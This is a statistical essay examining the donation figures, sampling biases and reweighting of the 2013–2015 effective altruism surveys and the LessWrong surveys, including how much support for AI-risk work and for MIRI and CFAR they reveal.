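In 2013 and 2014 the charity figure probably included gifts to MIRI and CFAR. If it did, and those gifts were unrelated to the rest of people's giving, the correlation between the two answers would equal the ratio of their standard deviations. That ratio was 0.70 in 2013 and 0.58 in 2014, and the published correlations were 0.73 and 0.62. Separate questions could also produce high correlations if the same wealthy people gave generously to everything, but such a close match in both years would then be a coincidence. The wording of the questionnaires should show whether the charity figure included these gifts, and anyone comparing the years ought to check it first.

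If this reading is right, MIRI and CFAR received 41% of the money in 2012 and 26% in each of the next two years. Even then, the drop may not reflect a change in the community's priorities. If three people each gave $50,000 to SIAI or CFAR in 2012, leaving them out would lower that year's share to 26% as well.

Adding donations to SIAI and CFAR also accounts for much of the apparent growth in giving between 2012 and 2013, because it raises the 2012 average from $444 to $753. The 2013 average was $1,181. If that figure actually excludes donations to MIRI and CFAR, the two organizations' share of the effective altruists' money that year would be 24% instead of 32%.

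### Donors in the 2014 effective altruism survey

Hurford and colleagues counted how many effective altruists had given to each organisation in 2013.

| Organisation | Donors |
|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 211 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 114 |
| GiveDirectly | 101 |
| MIRI | 77 |
| GiveWell, for its own use | 46 |
| CFAR | 45 |
| Deworm the World | 43 |
| Vegan Outreach | 27 |
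| The Humane League | 22 |
| 80,000 Hours | 21 |
| Project Healthy Children | 16 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 14 |
| Giving What We Can | 10 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 10 |
| Leverage Research | 7 |

The top three charities in the table were GiveWell's recommendations for that year. Together with Deworm the World and Project Healthy Children, which also work on health in poor countries, they account for 485 of the 764 entries, or 63%. MIRI and CFAR account for 16%.

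The 17 corrupted entries at the start of the raw data probably don't change MIRI's fourth place. They affected the column for the Against Malaria Foundation and possibly others, but GiveDirectly had 24 more donors than MIRI, and GiveWell had 31 fewer.

Of the 332 respondents who supported AI work as a cause, at least 255 had not given to MIRI that year. Some may have been students or may have given to other organisations working on AI.

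The ranking cannot show which charity received the most money, because Hurford and colleagues published no dollar totals for individual charities. The 588 effective altruists who reported their donations gave just over $5.23 million in 2013, of which one person gave $2 million. If that gift went to a charity with few other donors, the charity could be near the bottom of the table and still have received the most money.

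The average donation was $8,906 and the median was $450. Without the $2 million gift, the average was about $5,500. Nine people, including the $2 million donor, gave $100,000 or more, so together they gave at least $2.8 million, over half the total. The 238 people who gave something but less than $1,000 together gave at most 5% of the total.

*Effective altruism survey results*, which converted the currencies independently, found the same median of $450 but an average of $9,054. The median better represents a typical respondent, partly because mistakes in a few large entries hardly affect it.

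Hurford and colleagues calculated donations as a share of income only for people earning more than $10,000, because the percentages became absurd at very low incomes. Among these 362 people, the median was 3.2% and the average 11%, and 84 gave at least 10%. Elsewhere, the analysts put that last number at 72. They also report that 106 people gave at least 10% and earned at least $60,000. All 106 should be among the 84, so the two figures cannot both be right. Perhaps the larger one counts everyone with a high income who planned to earn to give, whatever they donated.

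### The 213 donors

There is a bigger discrepancy in how many people gave to charity at all. Hurford and colleagues write that 213 people gave to at least one charity, 95 of them gave to at least two, six gave to five or more, and two gave to seven. These figures don't fit the table of donors, whose entries add up to 764.

If the figures were right, 118 people gave to exactly one charity and 89 gave to two, three or four. Suppose all 89 gave to four, and that of the six people who gave to the most charities, four gave to six each and two gave to seven each. The total would be 118 + (89 × 4) + (4 × 6) + (2 × 7) = 512, which is still 252 short.

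The figure of 213 donors is also too low. Of the 588 effective altruists who reported an amount, 127 gave nothing, which leaves 461 donors, and a separate table of gift sizes also adds up to 461. The Against Malaria Foundation alone had 211 donors, so if there were only 213 donors in total, only two could have given exclusively to other charities, even though MIRI, GiveDirectly and several animal charities all had supporters of their own.

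An off-by-one error would explain the figures. If 213 people gave to at least two charities, 95 to at least three, and so on, then between 252 and 434 people gave to at least one charity in the table, which is consistent with there being 461 donors. This is only a guess, but anyone could test it by counting the donors in the public data file.

### Did the typical effective altruist give nothing?

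In *Portrait of EAs I know*, the pseudonymous critic su3su2u1 described people who had spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the best way to donate and had then given $200. When asked how many people this was based on, the critic admitted it was just a few, but argued that the surveys showed they were typical. The critic wrote that the median donation among effective altruists in the LessWrong survey was zero, and that $200 was enough to be in the top 60% of the effective altruism survey.

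The second figure is correct, since the cut-off for the top 60% was $198.91. The first is probably a misreading of the median gift to MIRI and CFAR, which was zero. The median gift to charity was $50 in 2013 and $100 in 2014, even counting respondents who rejected the label.

Someone who ran a student effective altruism club was disgusted by the post and replied that many of the club's members were in debt and skipping meals, and that they contributed by researching charities and writing about them. The organiser thought that most people with a stable income should give 10% and the rich more than half, but that a movement which dismissed anyone who couldn't afford to donate would exclude poorer people.

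Alexander replied that he himself had given almost nothing in medical school because he had almost no money, although he was already writing about effective altruism. Once he had a paid residency, he began giving 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, and he hoped eventually to give $25,000 to $50,000. Five years earlier, he wrote, he would have been one of the enthusiasts who reported $0 on the survey.

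Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, tested both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. He combined the two LessWrong surveys and removed 2014 respondents who said they had taken an earlier one, to avoid counting anyone twice. Among those remaining, the median donation was $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for others. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, but it was small in dollars and less than Gwern had expected.

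He then used regression to compare people of similar age and income. In his simplest model, effective altruists gave about 3.6 times as much as others (a coefficient of 1.27 on a logarithmic scale), which he rounded down to three. The model included a question about participation that only the 2014 survey asked, and it dropped anyone with a missing answer, so the estimate comes from 347 people, all from 2014. Its margin of error runs from about 1.7 to 7.4 times. Taking part in the community made almost no difference once the model accounted for whether people called themselves effective altruists.

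Gwern's factor of three depends heavily on whether people gave anything, as well as on how much they gave, because his scale counts going from nothing to $100 as twice as big a change as going from $1,000 to $10,000. It therefore does not mean that each effective altruist's gift was three times as large. Non-donors may also have avoided calling themselves effective altruists, which would inflate the estimate.

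Alexander's explanation had some support, since each additional year of age went with donations about 10% larger, even among people with the same income. But Gwern noted that the data included hardly any older effective altruists, and he thought they might turn out to give no more than other people their age. He wrote that a 20-year-old giving $60 instead of $20 is good, but hardly matters if the same person would have given $50,000 at 50 without ever hearing of effective altruism.

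The effective altruism survey gives some evidence that youth and low income reduced giving. A commenter on the forum version of Hurford and colleagues' report estimated that at least 70% of the people who had given nothing were full-time students or earned roughly the British minimum wage or less. Most had pledged more than 10% of their future income or had already given a significant amount in earlier years. Another reader argued that it is much easier to call yourself an effective altruist than to make sacrifices, and that removing students raised the figures less than one would think. The median donation was $200 for students and $940 for non-students, which is nearly five times as much but would be less than 2% of a $50,000 salary.

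The people who answered that survey may also have been unusually generous, even compared with other effective altruists on LessWrong. In their appendix, Hurford and colleagues report a median of $1,000 for non-students who had followed the LessWrong link, compared with $50 for non-student effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey. The $50 is suspiciously low because it equals the median for everyone who took the LessWrong survey, including students and people who said they were not effective altruists, so the analysts may have used the wrong group. The true gap is probably smaller than twentyfold, but some gap would be unsurprising, since a survey about effective altruism would appeal to people who had already acted on it.

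### Donations in the 2015 survey

According to *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, respondents gave $6,765,244 in total in 2014, with a median of $330. Of the 2,352 effective altruists, 885 (38%) had given to an organisation that was part of the movement or recommended by it. The Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly again had the most donors.

The low median, which worried several readers, is a poor measure of how much effective altruists gave, because the survey asked about donations made in 2014, before many respondents had joined the movement. When a reader pointed this out, one of the analysts recalculated the median for the 467 people who had been involved since 2013 or earlier and got $1,500. That figure may overestimate what newcomers would later give, because people who had lost interest in the movement would be less likely to take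 the survey.

The organisers could also compare donations across the two surveys for 56 people. Their median increase was $296.

The surveys differ on whether people who planned to earn to give (by taking well-paid jobs) donated more than others. In the 2014 survey, non-students with this plan had given a median of $1,845, about twice the median for non-students in general. But *EA donations* (2016), a blog post that quotes the full 2015 report, gives a median of $783 for the 236 non-students with this plan, which was less than for other non-students.

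The report attributed the low donations to many respondents saving or building their careers so that they could give more later. Among non-students who planned to earn to give, the median donation was $1,933 for the 112 who thought it was better for them to act now and $131 for the 59 who thought it was better to invest and act later. This fits the explanation, though people who had given little for other reasons may have found it convenient to say they were waiting.

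The blog post's author still found the figure for those acting now "severely embarrassing", because it was less than 10% of their income. Rohin Shah commented that it would be about 2% of a $100,000 salary, no better than an average American household gives. Shah assumed that salary, and the survey's question covered people who intended to earn to give but had not yet started, so many of them may have earned much less.

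The 316 people with earning-to-give plans, including students, gave $2,719,259, or 40% of the survey's total. A few large donors raised the average here as well, to about $8,600 per person, which is 11 times the median for the non-students in the group.

### Comparing the surveys with charities' records

GiveWell's 2013 records provide an outside check on how much of the movement's giving the surveys captured. Hurford and colleagues compared the gift sizes of GiveWell's donors with those of the effective altruists in their survey.

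| Amount given in 2013 | GiveWell's donors | Effective altruists in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 6 | 9 |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 6 | 6 |
| $10,000–$49,999 | 117 | 41 |
| $5,000–$9,999 | 167 | 44 |
| $1,000–$4,999 | 974 | 123 |
| $1–$999 | 7,136 | 238 |

GiveWell had 1,270 donors who gave at least $1,000, while the survey had 223. Even if all 223 were also GiveWell donors, the survey missed at least 82% of GiveWell's donors at that level. Many of the missing donors probably did not consider themselves effective altruists.

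Hurford and colleagues concluded that their survey represented big donors as well as GiveWell's records did. The similar numbers at the top of the table do not establish this, because the donors in each source could be entirely different people. The survey counted gifts to any charity, and at least three of its nine largest donors cannot be among GiveWell's six.

A reader of *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* compared the $6.8 million that respondents reported giving in 2014 with the donations that GiveWell attributed to its own research that year. The survey's total was about 20% of GiveWell's, or about half if grants from Good Ventures, a large foundation that works closely with GiveWell, were excluded. Some of the $6.8 million went to causes GiveWell did not recommend, so respondents' share of the money GiveWell influenced must have been smaller than these figures. The reader suspected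 that many people who followed GiveWell's advice were effective altruists who did not use the label, and suggested asking donors to the charities GiveWell recommended how they had chosen where to give, without mentioning effective altruism.

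## Who answered and who was missed

Gregory Lewis argued in a comment on the forum version of Hurford and colleagues' report that most results of the 2014 effective altruism survey could not be interpreted, because the people who answered probably did not represent the movement. His argument is sound, but it affects some figures far more than others. If LessWrong readers were three times as likely as other effective altruists to answer, correcting for this could lower the share who first heard of the movement on LessWrong from 31% to about 13%, but it would lower support for work on existential risk by only about two percentage points.

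### Lewis's argument

Lewis asked readers to imagine someone surveying Oxford's Christians by asking local churches to spread the word. The Catholic priest gladly promises to mention the survey after his sermon. Nobody can reach the Anglican vicar, but a secretary offers to put a note in the next newsletter. The evangelical pastor declines. The results suggest that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic and strongly opposed to abortion and contraception, mainly because the priest did the most to promote the survey.

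His case against the effective altruism survey rests on five claims:

1. The movement has subgroups, such as people who spend time on LessWrong and people who belong to Giving What We Can.
2. These subgroups differ on the things the survey asked about, including causes, donations and how people got involved.
3. Publicity for the survey reached them unequally.
4. Collecting more answers in the same way does not reduce the bias.
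5. Nobody knows how large the bias is.

Hurford and colleagues' tables support the claim that subgroups differ. Men made up 84.5% of the people who followed the LessWrong link and 70.1% of those the survey team contacted personally. In the LessWrong group, 21.2% were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 35.2% of the group from Facebook.

The publicity was unequal. LessWrong put the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can did not email it to members. The survey team had asked GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism to distribute it, but neither did, which Hurford and colleagues blamed on their own poor planning and the needs of those organisations. In a comment on the 2017 survey, someone from 80,000 Hours told Mulcahy and colleagues that the organisation had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. The commenter thought heavier promotion could probably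 have brought in more than twice as many responses, with more of them from people who had discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours.

A larger sample would not help. Suppose LessWrong readers make up a share *p* of the movement and are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. Their expected share of the sample is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*), which does not depend on the number of respondents. If they are 20% of the movement and three times as likely to answer, their expected share is about 43%. Chance might move the result by ten points either way with 100 respondents and by only one point with 10,000, but in both cases it would vary around 43% instead of 20%.

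Lewis wouldn't have been surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong readers by 5–10%, or if it had oversampled them by a factor of three. He argued that someone this unsure about the bias could learn little from the results. In his example, a person believes that half of effective altruists are men and expects the survey to overstate the figure by 15 points. The survey then reports 90%. Lewis thought this person should conclude that about 52% are men and that the survey overstated it by 28 points. (The two numbers should add up to 90, so he presumably meant 38.)

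The result in this example is 25 points higher than the 65% the person expected, and Lewis attributes only two of those points to the movement. If both uncertainties are normally distributed, that split is right for someone about 3.4 times as uncertain about the bias as about the movement. A person equally unsure of both would split the 25 points evenly and conclude that 62.5% of the movement were men. So the survey is nearly useless to people who already know the movement well, but can still be informative for those who don't.

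Lewis also doubted that people would adjust for the bias this carefully. If they didn't, poor data could make their beliefs less accurate. He estimated that the community had spent a couple of hundred hours on filling in the forms alone, and he did not think the results were worth that time. Someone with relevant expertise had raised the sampling problem within hours of the launch, and Lewis thought an early pause might have saved the survey.

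### The survey team's defence

Hurford and colleagues agreed that a convenience sample can be badly biased and that they could not tell whether theirs was representative. They replied that they had no list of effective altruists to sample from, that published studies of other hard-to-reach groups also used convenience samples, and that their survey was more reliable than anecdotes or earlier, smaller surveys. Hurford, Reese and Ash thought they had distributed the survey as well as they could, but Lewis and Bernadette Young, who had given feedback on the report, disagreed.

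The team also pointed out that the sample was large compared with estimates of the whole movement. This does help, because bias can distort the result less when fewer people are missing. If there were only 1,000 effective altruists, the survey missed 187 of them, and another 68 did not say where they had first heard of the movement. The true share who first heard of it through LessWrong would then be between 26%, if none of these 255 people did, and 51%, if all of them did. With 2,000 effective altruists, the range widens to 13–76%. The next survey found 2,352, so the wider range is more realistic, but it rules out very little.

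Hurford and colleagues also argued in the survey's defence that it mattered less who it had reached, because people from different sources gave similar amounts and supported similar causes. Their own table contradicts the claim about causes, because it marks the difference in support for existential-risk work as highly significant. Their test for donations could hardly have found a difference. They used analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between group averages with the spread of answers within the groups. A single gift of $2 million among 588 answers produces a standard deviation of about $82,000. With that much spread, the difference between the averages of two groups of 150 people would have to be about $19,000 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the average donation.

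The median donation was $1,000 among non-students from LessWrong, $905 among those from Facebook, and only $324 among those the team had contacted personally.

### A random sample of 28

About two months after the launch, the survey team asked 200 randomly chosen members of the effective altruism Facebook group to take the survey, with a chance to win $250. Only 28 did, and the team found no significant differences between them and the 165 people who had followed the Facebook link. A reader suggested also comparing the 28 with everyone in the survey, which can be done from the published figures.

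| | Random Facebook sample (28) | Facebook link (165) | All effective altruists (813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.7% | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Students | 34.6% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 32.1% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Supported poverty work | 75.0% | 75.8% | 71.2% |
| Supported environmentalism | 53.6% | 43.6% | 39.0% |
| Supported existential-risk work | 39.3% | 40.0% | 37.0% (risks other than AI) |

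The figures for poverty and existential risk are reassuringly close, but a sample of 28 is too small to show much. For a trait that about half of people have, the random sample and the link group would have to differ by about 29 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hurford and colleagues admitted that the sample was too small for most statistical testing and that the 14% who replied were unlikely to be typical of the 200.

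Some of the other 172 may have been fake accounts. The group's administrators believed that many members were spam accounts, and Larks, one of the moderators, guessed that about 30% of the accounts trying to join were fake. If 30% of the 200 were fake too, the response rate among real people was 20%. That is still far below the 58% who replied when Larks and the other moderators welcomed new members with a single question. People probably found one question from a moderator much easier to answer than a 40-question form.

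Even a perfect sample of the Facebook group would describe only that group, which David Moss thought was unlikely to represent the movement. Lewis agreed, but said he would trust percentages from a survey of the group more than those from the actual survey. He reasoned that Facebook users might be unusually young, but that people who cared about animals were probably about as likely to use Facebook as people who cared about poverty. He thought a LessWrong audience was more likely to be skewed on the questions the survey asked.

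### Two surveys of effective altruists on LessWrong

Hurford and colleagues also compared people who had followed the LessWrong link with self-described effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey. (They count 277 people for the link here and 288 elsewhere, without explaining the difference.)

| | 2014 survey, LessWrong link | 2013 LessWrong survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 27.2 | 25.0 |
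| Men | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| Students | 33.0% | 46.1% |
| Consequentialists | 76.1% | 78.7% |
| Atheists | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| Median income, non-students | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Median donation, non-students | $1,000 | $50 |

Consequentialists judge actions by their results.

The analysts concluded that they had not captured LessWrong's effective altruists well. They marked the differences in diet, moral philosophy and religion as significant at the 0.01 level, but the printed percentages give p-values of about 0.5 for diet, 0.4 for moral philosophy and 0.2 for religion. They also wrote that the 2013 group was significantly more male, although their table marks that difference as not significant.

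Age and student status differ clearly (p < 0.001). The effective altruism survey seems to have attracted older LessWrong readers who had already left university. The two surveys were less than a year apart, so ageing cannot explain an age gap of more than two years. The gap in donations is less reliable because the $50 figure may come from the wrong group of people, but older and richer respondents would probably give more.

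This comparison tests whether the LessWrong readers who took the survey were typical, which Lewis does not address. They might not have been, even if the survey had included the right number of them. Hurford and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the survey captured subpopulations accurately, which contradicts what they wrote about LessWrong readers.

### Giving What We Can's missing members

Giving What We Can had 644 members in November 2014, but Hurford and colleagues found only 72 respondents who had given at least 10% of their income, and worried that they had missed much of the group's membership. Those 72 would be 11% of the membership, or 13% using the figure of 84 given elsewhere in their report.

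Neither percentage is a response rate. Someone can give 10% without joining, and a student member who had pledged 1% would not be among the 72. The donations were also from 2013, before some of the 644 had joined. Counting the respondents who belonged to Giving What We Can would have been a more direct test, and a later survey came closer to that. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a guide to the sampling problems of the effective altruism surveys, 19% of Giving What We Can's members took part in 2018. Even that survey missed about four fifths of them, so the 2014 team was probably right to worry.

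Two further comparisons were even less useful. Charity Science's 42 interviews the year before had found the same share of men (75%) and a similar average age, but a median donation of 10% of income, compared with about 3% in the survey. Hurford and colleagues thought the survey's figure was better because Charity Science's interviewers had drawn on their personal contacts. They also found that 67% of the survey's donors of $2,000 or more were in their twenties, compared with 35% of GiveWell's. They wrote that this should neither reduce nor increase trust in the survey, because the two audiences were different. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison could not have revealed a problem with the survey.

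### What threefold oversampling would change

Reweighting can estimate how much the results would change if LessWrong readers had been oversampled. If they were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, each of their responses should count as a third. The 255 people who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong would then count as 85, which is 13.2% of the new total of 643 (85 plus the other 558 respondents).

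Of the 574 people who followed one of the three main links, 288 came from LessWrong, and 131 of those supported existential-risk work. Of the other 286, 107 supported it. Dividing the LessWrong numbers by three, to give that group less weight, leaves about 151 supporters out of 382 people, or 39.4%.

| How much more likely LessWrong readers were to answer | First heard of effective altruism on LessWrong | Supported existential-risk work |
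|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 31.4% | 41.5% |
| 1.1 times | 29.4% | 41.3% |
| 2 times | 18.6% | 40.1% |
| 3 times | 13.2% | 39.4% |

A result changes by the change in LessWrong's share of the sample multiplied by the difference between LessWrong readers and everyone else. For existential risk, LessWrong's share falls by 25 points, from 50% to 25%, but its readers were only 8 points more likely to support the cause, so overall support falls by a quarter of 8, or 2 points. For first contact, the difference is 100 points, because everyone in one group first heard of the movement on LessWrong and nobody in the other did. The result therefore changes by as many points as the group's share does.

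The same threefold correction has modest effects on other answers from people who followed the three links.

| | LessWrong link | Other two links | All three, as answered | All three, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 84.5% | 73.8% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Students | 33.0% | 49.8% | 41.5% | 45.7% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Supported poverty work | 65.6% | 73.8% | 69.7% | 71.7% |

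Hurford and colleagues did not publish support for AI work by link, but oversampling LessWrong would change the overall figure much only if support there differed greatly from support elsewhere. Suppose 60% of the people from LessWrong supported AI work and 30% of everyone else did, which would fit the published total of 40.8%. If people from LessWrong were oversampled threefold, the true figure would be about 35% of the movement.

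The 13% figure for first contact is close to a worst case. It is based on the assumption that the oversampled people were exactly those who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, but some people who first heard of it there may have stopped reading the forum and found the survey elsewhere. If 60% of those who followed the LessWrong link had first heard of the movement there, applying the correction to that link would lower the overall share from 31% to about 22%.

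Other samples suggest how large the oversampling might have been. The 80,000 Hours survey found that LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI together had introduced at most 21% of its respondents to the movement. If that was the true share, people who came through LessWrong were about 1.7 times as likely as others to answer the 2014 survey, or about 3.4 times as likely if the true share was the 12% that Larks found among new Facebook members. Neither sample was representative, and Larks asked only newcomers, a year later, but both make Lewis's threefold figure more plausible than his 5–10%.

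Reweighting cannot account for people who never had a chance to answer. If a third of the movement never saw the survey, and only 20% of them supported existential-risk work, including them would lower the LessWrong-corrected estimate of support to about 33%.

### Links and memories

These calculations treat everyone who followed the LessWrong link as a LessWrong reader, but respondents' own accounts don't match the links well. 288 people followed that link, while only 139 said they had found the survey on LessWrong. For Facebook, 165 people followed the link and 160 said they had found the survey in the Facebook group, but only 36 did both. The other 124 who said they had found it in the group came through another link or one the team could not trace.

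Hurford and colleagues suggested that friends had passed links on, that many people had seen the survey in both places, and that some had misremembered. Missing answers probably matter more. Of the 813 respondents, 282 are listed only as "other, unspecified" and 92 are missing from the published categories, so 46% gave no usable answer. If the same share of the 288 people who used the LessWrong link gave no usable answer, that would be about 132 people. Since 130 did name LessWrong, only about 26 would have named somewhere else.

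Mixing LessWrong readers with other people could hide a difference in their views, but it barely changes the reweighted figure. If only the 130 people whose link and memory agreed were LessWrong readers, and the other 158 had the same views as people from Facebook and personal contact, then 55% of the 130 would have to support existential-risk work to produce the published total. Counting each of the 130 as a third of a person lowers overall support to 39.0%, almost the same as the earlier reweighted figure, because the larger difference in views applies to fewer people.

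Later surveys had the same mismatch between the links people followed and what they remembered. The distribution report of the *EA Survey 2018 Series* shows that only about 20 of that year's 3,537 respondents came by the main LessWrong link, yet LessWrong was still among the most common first contacts. This is good evidence that the forum's high count in 2014 was not just a result of where the survey team had advertised, although Slate Star Codex and CFAR's former students also helped to distribute the 2018 survey.

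### The abandoned analysis

In September 2014, the analysts published a plan for four regressions to estimate how several factors together predicted people's donations, careers, causes and diets. The factors were where people had heard of effective altruism, which groups had involved them, how many effective altruist friends they had, their moral philosophy and where they took the survey. The analysts dropped the plan because people could name several causes and groups, which made the regressions difficult. They published mostly totals and percentages instead.

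Lewis called this a bit of a red flag. He understood that the team had chosen regressions because oversampling has less effect on relationships between answers. For example, an analysis that includes each respondent's source can compare the donations of vegetarians and meat-eaters from LessWrong, even if the sample has too many LessWrong readers. Oversampling those readers can still skew percentages for the whole movement.

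The reason for dropping the plan is not fully convincing, since the analysts could have treated each cause as a separate yes-or-no question. But with ten causes and many groups, they would have had to interpret hundreds of estimates. Even with regression, the results for donations would have been biased if generous people were more likely to answer, whatever their source.

The survey's counts are more reliable than its percentages, and Lewis accepted them as minimums. A reader who defended the counts pointed out that the data were already about a year old, so even perfect percentages would have been out of date, whereas most of the counts had probably risen. None of Lewis's objections affects the conclusion that at least 332 effective altruists supported AI work, provided that they answered honestly and only once. Ash checked for repeated names and email addresses and deleted the few duplicates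 he found. He did not record IP addresses, for privacy reasons, so someone who gave a different name could have answered twice.

### Forms left half-finished

Nearly a fifth of the 813 people in the sample did not state their gender or whether they were students, and one reader worried that something was wrong with the data. Ash explained that these questions came at the end and that the website saved each page separately. The reader then found that 30 to 50 people had skipped each earlier question, but 150 to 220 skipped each one after the form asked for details of income and donations. Some people may have stopped to look up the figures and never come back. Ash agreed that this could well have happened.

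Donation figures are especially vulnerable to this, because 225 of the 813 did not report an amount. If all 225 had given nothing, the median would fall from $450 to somewhere between $71 and $199. That assumption is extreme, and 127 people were willing to report giving nothing. But the missing answers could change the median donation much more than the oversampling of LessWrong could change measured support for existential-risk work.

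### Missing readers on LessWrong

Most of Lewis's argument applies to the LessWrong surveys too. In 2012, Alexander wrote that he did not know how many people belonged to the community and that his 1,195 respondents were probably only a small sample of it. One of his friends missed the survey because she spent her time in the chat channel instead of on the main site, and another mostly went to meetups.

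About 620 respondents that year had ever posted or commented on LessWrong. Another member counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments. Even if all 620 respondents had written that many, the survey would have reached only about 45% of those accounts. Some of the people it missed had probably left the forum by then.

Alexander also estimated that about 500 of his respondents had taken the 2011 survey, 400 had been around at the time but hadn't taken it, and 300 were new. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks. Here, 500 of the 900 respondents who had been around in 2011 had taken that year's survey, which suggests that it reached 56% of the community. Since 1,090 people took it, the community would have had about 1,960 members. The true number was probably higher, because people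 who answer one survey are more likely to answer the next, and this method misses readers who never answer any.

Judging by the 2012 results, those readers were mostly lurkers. About 75% of lurkers said they had not taken the previous survey, while about 75% of people who had written for the main section of the site said they had taken it. Lurkers still made up 46% of the 2012 sample, but their share of the readership could have been far larger, since nobody had counted silent readers.

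The missing meetup-goers probably did not change the measured rate of dual identification much. In 2016, half of the respondents who attended meetups called themselves effective altruists, compared with about 38% of other respondents. If the survey had undersampled meetup-goers by a factor of three, the true overall figure would be 41.5% instead of 39.2%. Missing lurkers could matter more because there may have been many of them. The results posts do not report how many of the lurkers who answered were effective altruists, but anyone could calculate it from the public data.

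In 2011, the most committed readers named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe more often than other readers did, so a survey that missed many casual readers probably overstated how common that opinion was.

### Facebook first in 2015

In May 2015, the EA Survey team asked the community whether its next survey should start with a chosen sample before trying to reach everyone. The team had already asked Lewis for advice on this and planned to follow it. That November, the team started with only the Facebook group.

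Posting the link only on Facebook dealt with a flaw in the 2014 links, because people who belonged to both communities could then answer as Facebook members. In 2014, they might have clicked on LessWrong's link first. Lewis had therefore warned against analysing only the people who had followed the Facebook link, since leaving out everyone who had followed LessWrong's link would produce a Facebook group with too few LessWrong readers.

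The people in this first batch still chose whether to answer, and *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* warns that they may not have been typical members of the group. The team then advertised more widely. The page with its LessWrong notice, *Take the EA survey, help the EA movement grow*, also listed the previous year's main findings, including that poverty was a popular cause, so some LessWrong readers may have seen how others had answered before they filled in the form.

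The 2015 effective altruism survey asked whether worries about not being "EA enough" sometimes stopped people from doing more in the community, and 436 people (37% of those who answered) said yes. A reader pointed out that the true figure was probably much higher, because people who felt this way were less likely to take the survey. Only about half of the 2,352 effective altruists in the sample answered the question, so even within the sample the true share could have been anywhere from 19% to 68%.

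### What later methods can and cannot fix

Pollsters can often correct a non-random sample by weighting it to match a census or an election result. Rethink Priorities explains that the effective altruism surveys have no such benchmark, so analysts cannot know which groups to count more heavily. For the 2020 survey, it instead tested how much each result depended on how respondents had reached the survey, as the calculations above do for LessWrong. The share of men ranged from 59% among people who had followed a shared link to 83% among those who had signed up for an email after an earlier survey. Rethink Priorities thought this range overstated the uncertainty, because neither group could make up nearly the whole movement.

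Adjusting the sample to match the Facebook group's gender and nationality might not help either. It would work only if the people of each gender and nationality who answered resembled those who did not. In 2014, older and richer LessWrong readers seem to have been more likely to answer, and counting LessWrong readers less heavily would not correct that.

One alternative is to have respondents recruit other respondents. *Survey design and implementation; analysis of survey data*, a set of notes on survey methods, describes one form of this, respondent-driven sampling, which is used for groups such as people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few participants, who recruit others, and then give less weight to well-connected people because they had more chances of being invited. Under the right conditions, this can produce unbiased estimates without a list of the population.

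Recruiting respondents through friends depends on members of the group knowing one another, and 59% of the effective altruists in the 2014 survey had five or fewer effective altruist friends. Someone who had read GiveWell's reports for years without knowing any other effective altruists might never be invited. Rethink Priorities worried that this method could make the surveys even more lopsided.

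It also suggested taking random samples from known groups and offering people much stronger incentives to answer. Giving What We Can had a list of its 644 members in 2014. If the survey team had chosen 100 of them at random and nearly all had replied, it could have estimated support for AI work among all the members to within about ten percentage points. This would have shown how members of Giving What We Can differed from the LessWrong readers who dominated the actual sample, though it would not have described the whole movement.

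## Whether the surveys show change over time

In both the 2014 and 2016 LessWrong surveys, 17.6% of the people who picked a most likely catastrophe picked unfriendly AI. The matching figures are weak evidence that individual rationalists kept their opinion of AI, because each survey reached so many new people. Among effective altruists, AI risk was far behind poverty in 2015 and level with it by 2024. The evidence that effective altruists changed their minds is stronger, and the best of it comes from 184 people who answered two surveys.

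### Minds, members and questions

In a club of 100 members, 20 might worry about AI one year and 30 the next. Ten members may have changed their minds. Or 40 members may have left, 8 of them worried about AI, and 18 of the 40 people who replaced them may have been worried, so that nobody's opinion changed. Or the secretary may have reworded the question. Someone who sees only the two percentages can't tell which happened. They would need to know how the same people answered both times, or at least when each member joined.

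Small changes to a survey form can change the results substantially. In 2014 Alexander renamed a political option from "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" without changing its description. He estimated in *2014 Survey Results* that liberals amounting to about eight percentage points switched to it, while the two groups' combined share stayed about the same. This shift is more than twice the largest change in unfriendly AI's share between any two LessWrong surveys from 2011 to 2016.

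### The "direct line" of 2011

The second LessWrong survey had 1,090 respondents, compared with 166 in 2009, yet most averages differed by no more than one or two percent. Alexander wrote in *2011 Survey Results* that this supported treating the results as "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion" rather than the views of one random group.

He was right that the agreement made luck an unlikely explanation for the 2009 results. At most 166 of the 1,090 people in the second survey could have answered the first, so about 85% or more were new, and the results were still similar. But Alexander had recruited both samples in the same way, so both could have had the same bias. If devoted readers were three times as likely as casual ones to answer each year, both surveys would overrepresent devoted readers' opinions by about the same amount, even though the second had six times as many respondents.

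Answers to the questions closest to AI risk also changed. The average probability people gave humanity of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe fell from 73.1% to 67.6%, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the median stayed at 80%. The median date for the Singularity moved from 2067 to 2080. Some readers thought that mentioning 2100 in the catastrophe question might have drawn people's guesses for the Singularity towards that year, so Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference. The test was weak unless he first removed the joke answers, because a t-test compares averages and he considered the average for this question useless.

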